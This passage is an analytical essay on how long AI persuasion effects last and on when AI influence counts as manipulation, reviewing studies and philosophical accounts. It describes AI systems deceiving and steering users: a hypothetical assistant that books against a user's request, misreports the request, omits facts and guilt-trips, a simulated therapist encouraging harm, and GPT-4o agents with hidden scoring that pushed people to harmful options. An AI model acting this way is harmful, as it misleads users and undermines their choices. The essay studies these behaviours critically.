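All three problems arise in Corbett and Tangen's (2025) experiment, *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*. They asked 375 people to rate 16 popular psychology myths from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), then targeted the myth each person rated highest, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. One group discussed that myth for three rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against it. Another group read a textbook-style passage, and a control group chatted with the AI about something unrelated. Everyone rated the myths again straight afterwards, after 10 days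 and after two months.

At first, the tutored group's belief in the myth was 36.55 points lower than the control group's, after adjusting for their starting beliefs. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* and put the gap at 20.77 points after two months. So 57% of the original gap remained, which could suggest that many people had gone back to believing the myth.

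But most of the 15.78-point narrowing happened in the control group. Between the rating right after the session and the one two months later, belief rose by 6.01 points in the tutored group and fell by 9.77 in the control group, although nobody had tried to correct the control group's belief. If the control group's belief had not changed, the gap would have been 30.54 points and retention would have been 84%.

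Regression to the mean probably explains part of the fall, since the researchers had selected each person's highest rating. Among people who completed every survey, control ratings fell by less than 4 points within the first session and by nearly 8 over the next 10 days, perhaps because people at first remembered and repeated the number they had just given. Some may also have looked up the answer.

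The 57% is still the right measure of the tutor's effect after two months, because the control group shows what tutored people would have believed without the tutor. But the figure is a poor measure of how far those people had returned to their old belief.

Drop-out makes the control group's fall in belief less certain. By two months, 20% of that group had left, compared with 11% of the tutored group and 8% of the textbook group. If the missing people still firmly believed their myth, the true fall was smaller. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues tested this by assuming those people's beliefs were 30 points stronger than estimated. The control group's share of the narrowing dropped from 62% to 39%, or to just over half when they kept the estimated ratings within the 0-to-100 scale.

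The result also depends on the comparison group. Corbett and Tangen described the tutored and textbook groups as converging because the difference between them was no longer statistically significant after two months. In the reanalysis, that difference was 9.8 points at first and 8.2 at the end, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Both groups moved back towards the myth by similar amounts.

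### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest of these follow-ups. People rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals, then discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them. They were not told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

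The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The ordinary workers moved people by 4.7 points and the debaters by 8.3. The debaters' effect rose to 9.7 points after two long sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. The AI moved people by about 13 points. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

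In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people rated the same proposals 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The researchers calculated that 14% of the AI's effect remained, and 5% of the humans'. Both sets of figures come from the same conversations, and people who had talked with an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked with a human. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, although they had registered the statistical models they used for it.

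These percentages are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's later effect is 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3% to 26% of its original effect. The humans' later effect could have been as large as 1.9 points, also 26% of their original effect. The data therefore show that the AI was still slightly more persuasive months later, but not that its influence fades more slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that it fades faster. They had reason to expect this, because long, rapid messages leave people less time to think of objections, and opinions formed with less thought tend to be less stable.

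In the earlier study of 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by about 60% a month, about 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the effect fades quickly and the rest fades slowly.

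The later study also tested behaviour. People talked with an AI or a professional canvasser about Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6. About four and a half months later, people received another £1 and could donate again. Neither conversation had a detectable effect on the second donation, and the AI's advantage over the canvassers shrank from 14.7 pence to 1.4 (95% CI −2.2 to 5.0).

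### An effect that seemed to grow

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reported that a chatbot's effect on people's moral judgments was larger after two weeks than at first. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, who rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at her job. After each rating, people talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, it talked about a neutral topic, such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 people rated the acts again.

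The researchers calculated how far each rating had moved in the chatbot's direction, as a fraction of the first rating. This index averaged 0.087 at first and 0.158 after two weeks, compared with −0.020 and 0.030 for the control acts. The difference between the two therefore grew from 0.107 to 0.128, or 120% of its initial size.

However, the chatbot was nearly always pushing ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The index counts this drift as successful persuasion for the acts the chatbot discussed, but for the control acts it only records whether ratings went up or down. A rating that falls from 8 to 7 over two weeks, for no particular reason, counts as +0.125 if the chatbot had argued about the act and as −0.125 if it hadn't.

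Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by looking separately at control acts that people had first rated above 5. Those ratings held steady during the session but fell over the next two weeks, while ratings of acts for which the chatbot had urged leniency didn't change significantly. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the fall in control ratings also narrowed the gap between the two sets of acts, so on this comparison the effect was shrinking.

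Where the chatbot had urged leniency, the ratings themselves fell by 0.50 points at first and by 0.67 after two weeks, while ratings of all the control acts fell by 0.03 and 0.20. The difference is 0.47 points both times, which fits an effect that lasted two weeks but isn't evidence that it grew. Even this comparison includes control acts whose ratings started below 5, so there was little reason to expect them to drift downwards. With only 47 people, the difference in the index at follow-up was barely significant (p = 0.043), even after the researchers removed two outliers.

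### Comparing the studies

The most durable effect on record may be the one in the conspiracy experiments. Costello and colleagues wrote in their original abstract that the reduction in belief was still there two months later, and The Decoder reported that the reduction had not changed. Both statements came before Costello and colleagues corrected their data in September 2026.

| Study | Delay | People | Measure | Retention |
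|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | 2 weeks | 47 young adults in Hong Kong | Rating of how immoral an act is | About 100%, probably too high |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 707 issues | 1 month | UK adults who talked with GPT-4o | Agreement with a political statement | 36–42% |
| Corbett and Tangen, reanalysed | 2 months | 325 of 375 believers in a psychology myth | Belief in the myth | 57% |
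| Costello and colleagues | 2 months | Americans who believed a conspiracy theory | Belief in the theory | Reported as unchanged, before the correction |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert persuaders | 5–10 months | 2,782 online participants | Agreement with a UK policy | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | About 4.5 months | Online participants who had talked about the charity | A new donation | None detectable |

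Delay can't explain all the differences, because changes in political opinions had faded more after one month than changes in beliefs about myths and conspiracies had after two. People keep hearing both sides of a political issue, which may reverse the effect of one conversation, but few are likely to hear new arguments for a myth such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains.

Recruitment may also matter. The myth and conspiracy studies selected people for their strong beliefs, so belief in both control groups should have drifted downwards, narrowing the gap with the treated groups. Corbett and Tangen adapted their procedure from the conspiracy study. It would be useful to know whether the control group in that study moved as much as theirs did. If it fell while the effect stayed the same size, the treated group's belief must have kept falling too.

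### After a choice

All of these studies began with a conversation about the subject. Evidence on how long attitudes last when they follow from people's own choices is older and less consistent. In the choice blindness experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, people who accepted a false answer still leaned towards it a week later. But *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, which used faces and Singaporean participants, found no difference in ratings two weeks after the choices. It contrasts this with a 2012 report by Sharot and colleagues that changes after a choice could last more than two years.

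Results conflict even over short periods. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes an experiment with books in which the spread between chosen and rejected items was the same half an hour after the choice as immediately after it. In another experiment, four minutes after choosing between jobs, people had come to like the rejected job more and the chosen one less, as if they regretted their decision. After 15 minutes the pattern had reversed, and after 90 minutes no change remained.

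A long follow-up does not remove the arithmetic problem in free-choice experiments. In the earlier example, someone whose true attitudes to two hotels were 7 and 5 had first rated both 6. If their tastes never change, their ratings three years later will still average 7 and 5, which is still a spread of 2 points. This false change lasts as long as the person's tastes do, even though a real change in attitude may fade. A follow-up is informative only if it uses a corrected design, such as the one Izuma and Murayama describe, and the control group could not choose until after the final rating.

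### What a lasting change is evidence of

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as politeness or inattention. This is reasonable for the 1.9 points that remained, although the same people ran the experiment and asked the questions. The other 11 points could have been politeness, or real changes of opinion that wore off.

We would also expect a change in attitude to fade if people had learned something, because they may forget the facts that convinced them or hear better arguments from the other side. Someone who changes their mind because of a good argument and changes it back because of a better one is sincere both times.

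How long a change lasts doesn't show whether the AI caused it fairly. In the expert-persuader study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05). People who can't tell that a claim is false have no particular reason to stop believing it sooner than a true one.

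### Acting with an AI, once or repeatedly

None of the follow-ups in the table isolates change caused by acting with an AI, and the writing-assistant results described earlier were measured soon after people finished writing. The closest case may be a study of medical trainees that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss. Trainees who had received advice from a systematically biased AI repeated its bias in later decisions they made without the AI. They had taken part in the decisions, but the bias affected their factual judgements rather than their preferences.

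The donation experiment is also relevant to whether the change lasts. If giving money makes people see themselves as supporters of a charity, or leads them to justify the gift by valuing the charity more, those who gave more after talking with the AI should have been more willing to give again. They were not detectably more willing. This is a weak test, though, because the AI persuaded only 6 percentage points more people to give something than the canvassers did, and because someone who has already donated may feel that they have done their share.

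The hotel experiment would need many more participants if it included a follow-up. If confirming the booking had an immediate effect of d = 0.2 and 40% of that remained after a month, the effect at follow-up would be d = 0.08. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 4,900 people at follow-up, compared with about 780 for the immediate effect. If 30% dropped out, the experiment would have to start with about 7,000.

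People also use the same assistant again and again, so a small effect that fades may still add up. Suppose each conversation moves someone by E points and a fraction r of the accumulated effect remains by the time of the next one. After n conversations, the total effect is

E(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹),

which approaches E / (1 − r). With 10 points per conversation and 40% left each time, the effect would level off at about 17 points after each conversation and 7 points just before the next. With an assistant that someone uses every day, much less would fade in between. If each day's suggestions moved a person by only 1 point and 95% remained the next day, the total would approach 20 points. This assumes that the twentieth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is unlikely if the AI keeps repeating itself.

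In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), Italian adults discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with the same AI model once a week for four weeks, and reported after each session how much their opinion had changed. The data could show how people respond as the conversations continue, but every participant talked with an AI, so there is no control group against which to measure how much of any change lasts. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 finished all four sessions, and those who stayed may have been the ones who enjoyed talking with an AI.

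Repeated use may also affect how well people judge claims for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake over a month. Discussing the items with an AI improved accuracy by 21% on average. But when people then judged new items alone, they did 15.3% worse in week 4 than at the start. Their accuracy before each session's conversation did not change significantly, so they may have been tired or stopped trying after getting help from the AI, rather than lost a skill.

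## When is the change manipulation?

A user's new liking for lively hotels could be real and last for years, and they could still object to how they acquired it. If they object that the assistant manipulated them, judging the complaint requires a definition of manipulation, and philosophers don't agree on one. According to *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018), most people place it somewhere between rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which forces a person's choice. Guilt trips, nagging, charm and exaggeration all fall in between, and it is hard to see what they have in common.

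Whether the hotel user has a fair complaint depends on what the assistant told them. Suppose it has already booked the lively hotel against their request, and then does one of four things:

- It truthfully says that the hotel has very thick windows, which matters because the user wanted quiet in order to sleep.
- It truthfully mentions the restaurants, the bar and the windows, but leaves out the karaoke that goes on until two in the morning.
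- It falsely says that the user had asked for somewhere lively.
- It admits that it failed to get a quiet hotel, offers to cancel, and then argues for keeping the booking.

Any of these could raise the user's rating from 5 to 7. The main accounts of manipulation differ on which of these the user should object to.

### Hidden influence

In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Someone who knows that a salesperson wants to sway them can be on their guard. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues likewise argue that people can't consent to influence they don't notice, and may fail to resist it.

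This account fits the false claim about the request well. A user who believes the claim will think the lively hotel was their own idea and won't ask what part the assistant played. The account also fits the one-sided explanation, because the user sees the three attractive facts but doesn't know that the assistant chose to leave out the karaoke.

The usual counterexample is a guilt trip. Suppose the assistant admits its mistake, then adds that it searched for hours and that all this work will go to waste if the user cancels. The user can see what it is doing, but many people would still call it manipulative. Carroll and colleagues reply that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. That leaves out the user who keeps the booking out of guilt while thinking that guilt is a silly reason. This user hasn't been convinced, and they haven't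 been coerced either, because they could easily cancel.

It is also unclear what has to be hidden. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that a system is involved. The hotel user may understand the remark about the windows without knowing that training rewarded explanations for raising ratings. If that makes the influence hidden, almost everything a commercial assistant writes is manipulative, including relevant truths. Some philosophers say instead that the manipulator's intention must be hidden, but a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone can be manipulative without hiding any intention.

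### Influence that gets around reason

On another account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without thinking about it, if such advertisements worked. None of the four hotel explanations bypasses the user's reason. Even the false claim changes the user's mind only because the user draws a sensible conclusion from it.

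A broader version counts any influence that isn't rational as manipulation. Under this definition, dressing up for a job interview is manipulation, and so is printing a frightening picture on a cigarette packet.

On more recent accounts, manipulation leaves people able to reason but makes them reason worse. Massimo Renzo, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, describes it as using people's ability to act on reasons to keep them from responding properly to the reasons they have. The one-sided explanation does this because the user mistakes a selection of good points for a fair sample.

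An assistant may be to blame for leaving out some facts about a hotel, even though it can't list them all. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice, which are sometimes defended as unavoidable. Its example is that a passenger on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door as it closes.

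These accounts still need to specify which reasons count. Suppose the hotel had called off that week's karaoke without telling anyone. Not mentioning the karaoke would hide nothing that affected the user's sleep, but it would hide something they had good reason to consider when deciding whether to cancel their booking.

### Leading someone astray

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that a manipulator adjusts. People have ideals for each. For example, beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation. On his account, manipulating someone means trying to make them fall short of these ideals. An advertiser does this by leading viewers to think that a car will bring them youth and sex appeal.

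Noggle's account can explain what is wrong with the guilt trip, since a user has no reason to feel guilty about cancelling a hotel they never asked for. It also covers the missing karaoke, because he counts it as a fault to pay too much attention to what matters less.

Pressure is harder to explain on the view that manipulation is trickery. Suppose the assistant asks "Are you sure?" every time the user tries to cancel, until the user gives up. The user has no false beliefs and feels only the irritation anyone would feel. Some philosophers therefore say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. This covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why both count as manipulation.

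*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's account as the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept of manipulation. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this kind of account the most influential but argues that it fails where it matters most.

Noggle's account is difficult to apply to AI because it uses the ideals as the manipulator sees them. A travel agent who mistakenly believes that the user asked for somewhere lively, and says so, isn't manipulating them. An assistant that made the same claim because it had summarised the conversation badly wouldn't be manipulative either. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, say that the fault in the person's state of mind must be objective. On that view, the bad summary would produce the right kind of fault, but Hanna also describes manipulation as intentional.

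### An account made for AI

Carroll and colleagues don't offer a single definition. They describe four features that a definition for AI might use:

- Incentive: influencing people raised the system's reward in training.
- Intent: the behaviour makes sense as part of a reasoning or planning process about how it will affect some objective.
- Covertness: people don't know how the system is trying to change them.
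- Harm: people end up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

The simulated booking assistant described earlier, which hid a failed booking and cast doubt on the trip, fits this account well. It had an incentive, it behaved this way regularly, and the user couldn't see the error. A user who gave up a trip they wanted would also be worse off.

No single feature is enough to make a change in belief manipulation. A program that chooses maths exercises would be useless without an incentive to change what students believe, and students may even have asked for that change. Harm isn't clearly necessary, since many people would call it manipulative to trick someone into a good decision. An incentive isn't necessary either, because an untrained system could in principle manipulate someone by chance. Carroll and colleagues think covertness probably is necessary, which raises the problem of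 the guilt trip again.

The table applies the accounts to the four versions of the hotel case. It uses the more recent form of the reason account because none of the versions would be manipulation under the strict form.

| What the assistant says | Hidden influence | Makes reasoning worse | Short of ideals, as the assistant sees them | The four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and relevant fact | No, unless the training incentive must be visible | No | No | Incentive |
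| True but one-sided reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it treats the karaoke as relevant | Incentive, covertness, harm if the user sleeps badly |
| False claim about the request | Yes, unless the user could easily check | Yes | Yes, unless it is an honest mistake | Incentive, covertness, harm if the user would have cancelled |
| Open admission, then persuasion | No | Only if the arguments mislead | Only if it plays on guilt or something similar | Incentive |

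The table leaves out intent because the assistant's words alone don't reveal it. The same sentence could come from planning, a habit learned in training, or a mistake.

The accounts agree fairly well about the one-sided explanation, even though every statement in it is true. They disagree more about the false claim, which seems the worst of the four. The user can scroll up and read their own request, so its influence may not count as hidden. If the assistant made an honest mistake, Noggle's account doesn't count the false claim as manipulation.

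They also disagree about the open admission. It is the most honest of the four, but it leaves the assistant plenty of room to apply pressure, which an account based on covertness wouldn't cover. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practice, whether an influence is manipulation often matters less than which feature of it people object to and whether that feature is a problem. The hotel user might object that the assistant lied, left something out or wouldn't stop asking, and each of these needs a different fix.

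### Whether a system can manipulate without meaning to

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think manipulation has to be intentional. If they are right and assistants have no intentions, an assistant can't manipulate anyone, although a company could use one to manipulate people.

Other philosophers require less. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want some result and be reckless about how one gets it. Michael Klenk considers manipulators negligent because they don't care whether their method of influence shows people a reason to do what the manipulator wants.

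Klenk's view comes close to describing an assistant that has learned from ratings to give whatever explanation raises them. But if the assistant would have said anything that worked, then on this view even its true remark about the windows is manipulative, because it was true only by luck. It seems wrong to tell a user that they were manipulated by a true and relevant remark. Klenk's account is more convincing as a judgement of the assistant's general behaviour than of a single message.

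Negligence also seems to require someone who could have taken more care, perhaps the company. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that an AI system's intention could be taken from its designers, the purpose of the product, the user, or the foreseeable effects. A company that trains an assistant on ratings and never checks its explanations could foresee that some of them will mislead people. The user can then blame the company even if the assistant has no mind.

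Carroll and colleagues also avoid claims about minds, since they define intent by how a system behaves. They discuss a test from Zachary Kenton and colleagues that checks whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Developers could try this by telling the assistant that users now give their ratings before they read the explanation. If it stops praising the hotels it books, it was probably using the praise to get good ratings. If it stops only after further training, the training process is responding to the ratings, and the finished assistant may just be repeating behaviour it learned earlier.

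It also matters whether the behaviour is a pattern or an accident. Carroll and colleagues think it would be too strict to call a system manipulative because it did something covert and harmful once while trying out behaviours at random. The simulated therapist that singled out users who would reward harmful encouragement is harder to excuse as an accident, though its behaviour doesn't prove it was planning anything.

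### Asking the user afterwards

A company could ask users whether they approve of how they have changed, instead of settling on a definition of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users questions both before and after the change. For example, Facebook could ask people how much time they want to spend on the site next month, have its recommender take the answer into account, and later ask whether they approve of any change in what they want. The researchers add that companies may not like the answers, since a company that earns money from attention has a reason to ignore users who want to spend less time on its site.

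The main problem with asking people afterwards whether they approve of the change is that the influence may have produced their approval. This makes the test circular, and an assistant is more likely to pass it the more completely it changes people.

A change can be manipulation even when the person has good reason to approve of it. In the encyclopedia's example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. She may be grateful for the rest of her life, but it would still have been better if the friend had found another way to help.

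John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) suggests a better question. Roughly, he says that a desire is someone's own if they didn't resist how it developed, or wouldn't have if they had paid attention to the process. They must also be able to think about this without self-deception and with nothing impairing their reflection. So the researcher should explain to the hotel user how the change came about and then ask whether the user objects to that, instead of asking, "Are you glad you like lively hotels?"

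This is less circular because the two questions can have different answers. The user might keep booking lively hotels and still be angry that the assistant misreported their request.

The problem partly remains, because the person looking back is the one who changed. Over several months, an assistant might also persuade someone that only results matter and that it is fussy to care how one's tastes arose. That person wouldn't object to anything. Christman could reply that the assistant had impaired their reflection. But he would then need to explain which influences impair reflection and which merely change someone's mind, and a definition of manipulation was supposed to provide much of that explanation.

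In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster looks at preferences that adapt to what people can get. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster argues that the fox changes his mind without choosing to or noticing, and would probably want the grapes again if he could reach them. Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, and with people who learn from experience.

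The hotel user's preference could change as the fox's did, even if the assistant never explains anything. Once the booking is made and cancelling costs money, the lively hotel may start to look better. Elster's account suggests testing this by offering the user both hotels again, with rooms free and no cancellation fee. If they go back to the quiet one, they had probably only adapted to the booking. If they have learned something about what they like, they should still choose the lively one.

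The test has limits. A false story about building works next to the quiet hotel would also keep the user away from it, so a preference can persist when the user chooses freely even though it is based on a lie. People may also return to the quiet hotel because they have forgotten a good argument, as the follow-up studies of persuasion suggest.

A more general objection is that every preference has causes. Kanwal and Tran point out that institutions often shape preferences on purpose. Schools try to teach fairness and tolerance, and health campaigns try to make people want to give up smoking. If an outside cause were enough to disqualify a preference, the user's original wish for quiet wouldn't count either. It might come from growing up beside a railway line, or from an advertisement for a country hotel.

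This shows that the user's earlier preference isn't automatically more authentic than the later one, but some causes of preferences may still be less acceptable than others. Christman and Elster both agree that preferences have causes, and try to separate the causes people would accept from those they wouldn't. A developer could combine their tests with a question asked in advance. Users would say what kinds of influence they accept, learn afterwards what the assistant did, and then choose again with every option open. It would be harder for an assistant to pass all three tests than to get a good rating.

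### Agents with hidden aims

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an adviser secretly works against the person it advises. Each of their 233 participants considered three imaginary situations involving either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful fitness tracker might look cheap but need a subscription that puts the buyer over budget. People rated the four options out of 10, discussed them with an AI agent for at least 10 turns, and rated them again.

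Each person was randomly assigned one of three agents, all running on GPT-4o. The neutral agent was instructed to help the user. The second agent had a secret scoring system that gave it 100 points if the user chose one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the good one. The third agent had the same scoring system and a list of psychological tactics.

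| Situation and outcome | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Purchases: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
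| Emotional problems: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional problems: found the agent helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Emotional problems: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The first row comes from the paper's results section, while the abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with a hidden aim. The difference between the two agents is large in both sources.

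People whose agent had a hidden aim also rated the option it was promoting higher (d = 0.34 to 0.68) and the good option lower (d = 0.54 to 0.84) than people with the neutral agent did.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that people were largely unaware of the manipulation and found the manipulative agents about as helpful as the neutral one. The claim about helpfulness fits the simpler agent's advice on emotional problems, where the rates were 86.4% and 87.1%. It fits purchases less well, since the agent with tactics scored nearly 19 points below the neutral one. More people may also have been suspicious than the study counted, because the researchers didn't ask about hidden motives and counted only people who mentioned one in a general comment. Even so, most people who had been steered towards a bad choice thought they had received useful help, which is another reason not to treat approval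 as evidence that an adviser behaved well.

The experiment shows that covert influence can work, but it doesn't show that secrecy is the reason. Nobody who met an agent with a hidden aim knew about the aim, so there was no informed group to compare them with. The experiment could have included another group who were told at the start that the agent earned points for selling subscriptions. If about 60% of that group had still moved to harmful options, hiding the aim would have made little difference to the result, though it would still have been wrong.

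There are some hints that this could happen. Warnings didn't protect people from the biased writing assistant. In the purchase situations, about twice as many people noticed something odd about the agent with tactics as about the simpler one, yet the two agents were about equally effective. This evidence is weak because each group had only about 39 people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a more direct approach, which is to measure whether people's beliefs change less when an interface points out manipulation during the conversation.

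Few of the tactics were outright lies. Only 3.9% of the third agent's replies about purchases, and 1.9% of those about emotional problems, contained invented information. More often, the agent made people feel good, as it did in 45.8% of its replies about emotional problems, or diverted their attention. A rule against false statements would have covered few of these tactics. Noggle's account would cover more, since it includes misplaced attention and unsuitable emotions.

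The participants were also choosing for an imaginary person whose needs the researchers had written. Many may have changed their view of what would suit that person without changing what they wanted themselves. Nobody's money or friendship was at stake, and the second ratings came straight after the conversation. The main tests also appear to treat each person's three decisions as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. This is unlikely to explain differences of 30 percentage points, though.

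At the end, the researchers told everyone about the hidden aims and explained which options were best. If they had then asked for one more rating, they would have come close to running Christman's test.

### What the rules cover

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems. The ban applies only to systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. These must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

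The hotel case falls well short of this because a noisy room or a cancellation fee isn't significant harm, even if the assistant lied. The ban also concerns decisions, so it wouldn't cover an assistant that changed what millions of people liked without leading them to do anything harmful. It would more likely apply to a deceptive agent that sold people unsuitable weight-loss medication, one of the products in Sabour and colleagues' experiment.

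It is less clear whether the ban covers influence that nobody intended. The words "aim or effect" suggest that it does, and according to the Act's introductory text, the company need not have intended the harm. But the word "purposefully" suggests that it doesn't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), published before the Act became law, proposed using incentives, intent and covertness to identify purposeful techniques, so that systems that manipulate people only incidentally would be treated differently. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret the ban more broadly, so that it can cover techniques a system learned in training. Courts may still have to decide the limits of that interpretation. Financial regulators disagree on a similar question. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

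In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, the rules it writes for its own models, OpenAI instructs them not to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users. Its examples of steering include selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts. The rule fits the missing karaoke well. It less clearly covers an assistant that praises every hotel it books because training rewarded the habit, since such an assistant may not have an agenda.

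In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic instructs its model Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which would rule out the guilt trip. The constitution also includes a check that resembles the hidden-influence account: if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

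That check works only if the model recognises what it is doing. When Williams and colleagues had their model write out its reasoning, it nearly always presented its harmful advice as good for the user, and a model like that would have no reason to be uncomfortable. The check also fails for an assistant that has saved a false note about what the user wants and sincerely repeats it. Written instructions can forbid lies and guilt trips, but someone has to measure what users want with and without the assistant to find changes that neither the company nor the model intended.
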